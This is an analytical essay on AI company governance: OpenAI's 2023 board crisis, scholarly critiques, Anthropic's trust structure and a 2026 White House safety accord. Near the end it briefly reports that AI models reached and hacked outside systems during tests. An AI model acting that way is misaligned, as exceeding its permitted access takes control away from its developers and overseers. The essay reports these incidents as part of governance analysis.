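Rules about who may join an AI company's board matter only if the board can use its powers. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a stronger legal right to put safety ahead of profit than almost any other company's directors. But they could not stop Altman from returning within a week of his firing, and many lawyers and commentators concluded that the legal right gave them little power in practice.

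The firing was an imperfect test of that right because the directors weren't trying to keep a profitable but dangerous model off the market. In one respect this makes their failure look worse, since boards often replace chief executives, and withholding a product worth billions would probably meet even more resistance. But directors who could point to a specific danger might have won over OpenAI's staff more easily, as some had joined because of its mission.

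### Where the leverage came from

Employees had the most immediate leverage, and much of it came from how OpenAI paid them. Startups rarely have enough cash to compete for scarce engineers, so they offer shares in future profits. OpenAI's staff had had few chances to sell their shares before the planned sale to Thrive. During the crisis, some investors were considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), the sale eventually closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

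If everyone had left for Microsoft, those shares would probably have become worthless anyway, so the employees' letter made more sense as a way to force the board to give in than as a plan to leave. The threat was still believable because skilled AI developers could easily find other work.

Microsoft's job offer made the threat stronger. Without it, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs separately, and many might have waited to see what their colleagues did. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Scientific American noted that most of Microsoft's $10 billion investment consisted of cloud computing credits, which it was delivering in installments. Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't seem to have openly threatened to cut off access, but the directors must have known it could.

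Equity and computing power would have put pressure on any board that fired Altman. The directors' best response would have been a convincing public explanation, but they chose to stay silent, even if they had some good reasons. If half the staff had believed them, Microsoft could have hired only part of the company, and the directors would still have had the rest to govern.

### Protection against the wrong people

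*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a public company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution accept the higher price. Directors who want to keep control then adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can.

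The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI had done that about as thoroughly as a company can. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the board needed protection from OpenAI's employees and Microsoft instead. OpenAI had given both groups large financial stakes and could not operate without either. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but superstakeholders can also stop the work.

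This account best explains why the board's formal control failed. It is more exact than the common summary that investors won. The legal scholar Gadinis (2026) repeated that summary in a July 2026 lecture, describing the nonprofit as keeping formal control "until investors overwhelm it". Investors such as Thrive had been pressing for Altman's return for two days without success when the staff threatened to leave.

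The theory explains the employees' behavior less convincingly. The chapter presents its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. Employees also liked Altman, feared for their jobs and had heard no good reason for the firing, so they might have revolted even if OpenAI had paid them entirely in cash. Sutskever was willing to risk his own large stake by firing Altman.

The chapter considers several ways to weaken superstakeholders. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents, but somebody would have to measure safety, and some dangers might appear only long after the usual three-year performance period. A company could also borrow from investors who share its mission and use the money to pay staff in cash. One proposed bond needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals, and another turns into shares if the founders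 abandon the mission. Finding enough buyers would be difficult, since OpenAI had already learned that donations and investments with capped profits couldn't cover its costs.

### Mission-driven directors as a danger

Investors like Khosla concluded that directors with strong beliefs about AI should not have power over a company. During the crisis, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Fried and Reiter, who quote him, have since made the most developed scholarly case against boards like OpenAI's. Earlier critics mostly feared that such directors would do too little, because a company's need for money would eventually outweigh their objections. Fried and Reiter argue that these directors can also do too much, hurting investors and damaging the mission they are supposed to protect. They call this combination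 "double trouble".

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors, who would choose their own successors, protect its social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli distributor. The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever then settled with the distributor by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

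Fried and Reiter think much the same happened at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, Altman returned, and Sutskever, Murati and other researchers with a reputation for caring about safety left, some to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

Fried and Reiter are clearly right about the danger to investors, but the evidence that the firing harmed OpenAI's mission is weaker. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have treated its safety teams if the directors had not fired Altman, and Leike thought safety had been losing ground for years. Murati is also a poor example, since she described her complaints about Altman as management problems. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases of directors whom investors could not remove.

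They also rely on the early explanation of the firing. Citing articles from the first few days, they write that worries about safety apparently motivated it at least partly, although they allow that the directors might simply have disliked Altman. Other legal scholars have used the same explanation. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe concern about AI safety as the rationale offered for the upheaval, though the board's announcement didn't mention it. If the directors acted mainly because they couldn't believe what Altman told them, the episode is weaker evidence that safety beliefs make directors reckless. It still shows that directors who don't answer to investors can nearly destroy a company.

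Fried and Reiter predict that few other companies will choose such boards. That seems likely, since founders and investors have to agree to them in advance and can now cite November 2023 as a reason to refuse. But public officials wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control. In December 2024, the company announced a plan that would have ended that control, partly because the investor SoftBank wanted a conventional company without a profit cap. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

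### The case for law

Toner and McCauley drew almost the opposite conclusion from Khosla's. In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, they defended removing Altman but said they no longer believed that OpenAI could govern itself. They wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024). They wanted governments to create effective regulation immediately. As evidence, they cited their own experience, Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff.

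The two directors lost the fight, so they have an obvious reason to blame the system instead of their own tactics. Profit incentives don't explain why the board checked so little before it acted or gave no examples afterward. But their argument doesn't depend on whether they handled the firing well. If protecting the public requires part-time directors to outmaneuver a popular chief executive, his staff and one of the world's largest companies, it will often fail, because most boards will make mistakes too.

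Toner and McCauley acknowledged in their essay that regulation could also fail. Poorly designed laws might burden small companies and reduce competition, and the leading AI companies might shape the rules to protect themselves from newcomers. They therefore wanted policymakers to act independently of those companies. Business Insider noted that the month before, the Department of Homeland Security had announced a 22-member board to advise it on using AI safely in critical infrastructure. The board's members included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Alphabet.

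Scholars who disagree about what went wrong at OpenAI also doubt that company boards can protect society from dangerous AI. *Amoral Drift* ends by advising people who think AI seriously threatens society not to leave the problem to private companies. Fried and Reiter reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Even if one company's directors abandoned a dangerous but profitable project, they argue, a competitor without such directors would take it up. They don't claim that law will solve the problem either, because they think government has limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this quickly.

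### The case for better directors and procedures

It is also possible that OpenAI's structure was sound and the directors used it badly, as the governance reading implies. David Schizer's testimony for Musk at the 2026 trial gives this view some support. He described how well-run nonprofits usually behave, drawing on his scholarship and three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees.

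Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its managers but doesn't do their work for them. Choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important jobs, and it may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. He said it would be unacceptable if Altman failed to give the board complete and reliable information, Piedmont Exedra reported. By this standard, OpenAI's directors did something ordinary when they fired a chief executive they no longer believed, and they didn't need an unusual philosophy to justify it.

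His evidence has limits. Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000, and he relied on Molo's version of the facts. He explained what a board is entitled to do, but most of his reported evidence doesn't concern how it should do it. Much of his testimony was about money. He said the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. When a lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of the mission it couldn't afford, Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

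OpenAI named three professors of its own: Daniel Hemel of New York University, Peter Frumkin of Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania, and John Coates of Harvard. Musk's lawyers objected that their testimony would be repetitive, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026). Hemel testified that it is "very much the norm" for large nonprofits to have for-profit affiliates, which are often large compared with their parents. AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand* reports that he cited Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. This answers the charge that OpenAI's structure was improper, but it doesn't help much in understanding the November 2023 firing. As Fried and Reiter note, the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so its directors have no outside investors to upset.

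Research on companies controlled by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe, is more encouraging. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that studies have found these companies fairly successful commercially. They seem to keep to their missions better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers. OpenAI didn't have that separation in 2023, when half the board worked for the company. But Fried and Reiter warn against relying on such examples. The foundation that controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk pays for its work out of the company's profits, so its interests are much the same as those of other shareholders. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, could require its directors to give up a very profitable product.

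Better procedures would probably have helped in 2023, but it is less clear that a company can choose steadier directors without also choosing ones who will never use their power. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote that OpenAI's current board was pressing the company harder to deliver returns for investors, and that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination". If she is right, the board may be calmer because Altman now keeps it properly informed, or because its members care less about what alarmed their predecessors, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

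### How Anthropic's trust compares

Anthropic tried a different design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in which up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company appoint a majority of its directors. The arrangement dates from June 2023, five months before the firing, so it cannot have been a response to it. The comparison below follows Fried and Reiter, who examined Anthropic's charter.

| | OpenAI's board in November 2023 | Anthropic's trust in early 2026 |
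|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the guardians | The directors chose one another | Anthropic chose the first trustees; trustees now choose new ones after consulting the company |
| What they control | Every board seat | Four of seven board seats |
| Who can override them | Not the investors; attorneys general could enforce the charitable purpose | A supermajority of stockholders, of undisclosed size |
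| What events have tested | The power to fire the chief executive, which the board could not make stick | No public conflict so far |

The most important difference is that stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's legal advisers called this power "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Using it requires a supermajority, and the advisers have said only that the required size rises over time. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own slightly less than 2 percent of the company, or about 13 percent together. If votes follow shares, they could block a change on their own only if it required more than about 87 percent of the vote. A stock market listing would probably shrink their share and so reduce their power to block changes.

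If the trust's four directors wanted to fire Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they would have a 57 percent majority of the seven-member board. But some decisions need either 61 percent of the directors or the consent of a particular director chosen by investors. Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that lists these decisions, so it's unclear whether firing a chief executive is one of them. As of April 2026, one of the four was Amodei's sister, Daniela. Even if they succeeded, stockholders could then vote to change the trust.

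The switch therefore gives investors a legal way to do something like what OpenAI's staff and backers did by threatening to leave. It could make a crisis shorter and less damaging, but it makes the trustees weaker than OpenAI's directors formally were. Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism. That assumes investors would recognize the danger in time and agree with the trustees about it, but even people at AI companies tend to argue about such dangers.

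The design does not address superstakeholders. Anthropic also pays its employees partly in equity, and Google and Amazon have invested heavily in it. Its trustees would face many of the same pressures if they backed removing a popular founder.

The trust also has little protection against trustees who do too little. The company and some of its larger stockholders can sue to enforce its terms, but *Amoral Drift* points out that stockholders are unlikely to sue when trustees allow something unsafe and profitable. The trustees serve one-year terms, and by January 2026 only one of the original five remained. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI director, and Zach Robinson, who was running the American arm of Effective Ventures when he joined the trust. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened a commitment to pause work on potentially dangerous models, saying it would no longer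 pause if a competitor had released a model at least as good. The trustees' opinion of this change isn't publicly known.

Gadinis observes that the trust "has never been stress-tested". The lack of a crisis could mean that the trust works well, that the trustees avoid conflict, or that they and the company haven't yet had a serious disagreement.

### Auditors and internal teams in 2026

Toner had suggested another approach in a TED talk in April 2024, a month before the Economist essay. She wanted AI companies to disclose more about what their systems can do and how they manage the risks, and to report serious incidents, as happens after plane crashes. She also wanted outside "AI auditors" so that "the companies aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*.

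OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business promised something similar on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

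On 3 December, the companies added deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. The commitment on boards is weaker, since each company only "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the January date to review its compliance, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

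The accord's sponsors don't seem to have cited the 2023 firing as a reason for it. They had more recent problems to deal with, since AI models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached outside systems during tests. Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Toner's proposal came earlier, but there is no sign that the White House took the idea from her.

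Even so, the fourth layer would have helped with one of the old board's problems, because a committee that heard directly from auditors could have checked what Altman said about safety reviews. It would have been much less useful for finding out whether he had misrepresented McCauley's opinion, and it wouldn't have changed who could threaten to leave.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, an approach Toner and McCauley had concluded doesn't work. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.
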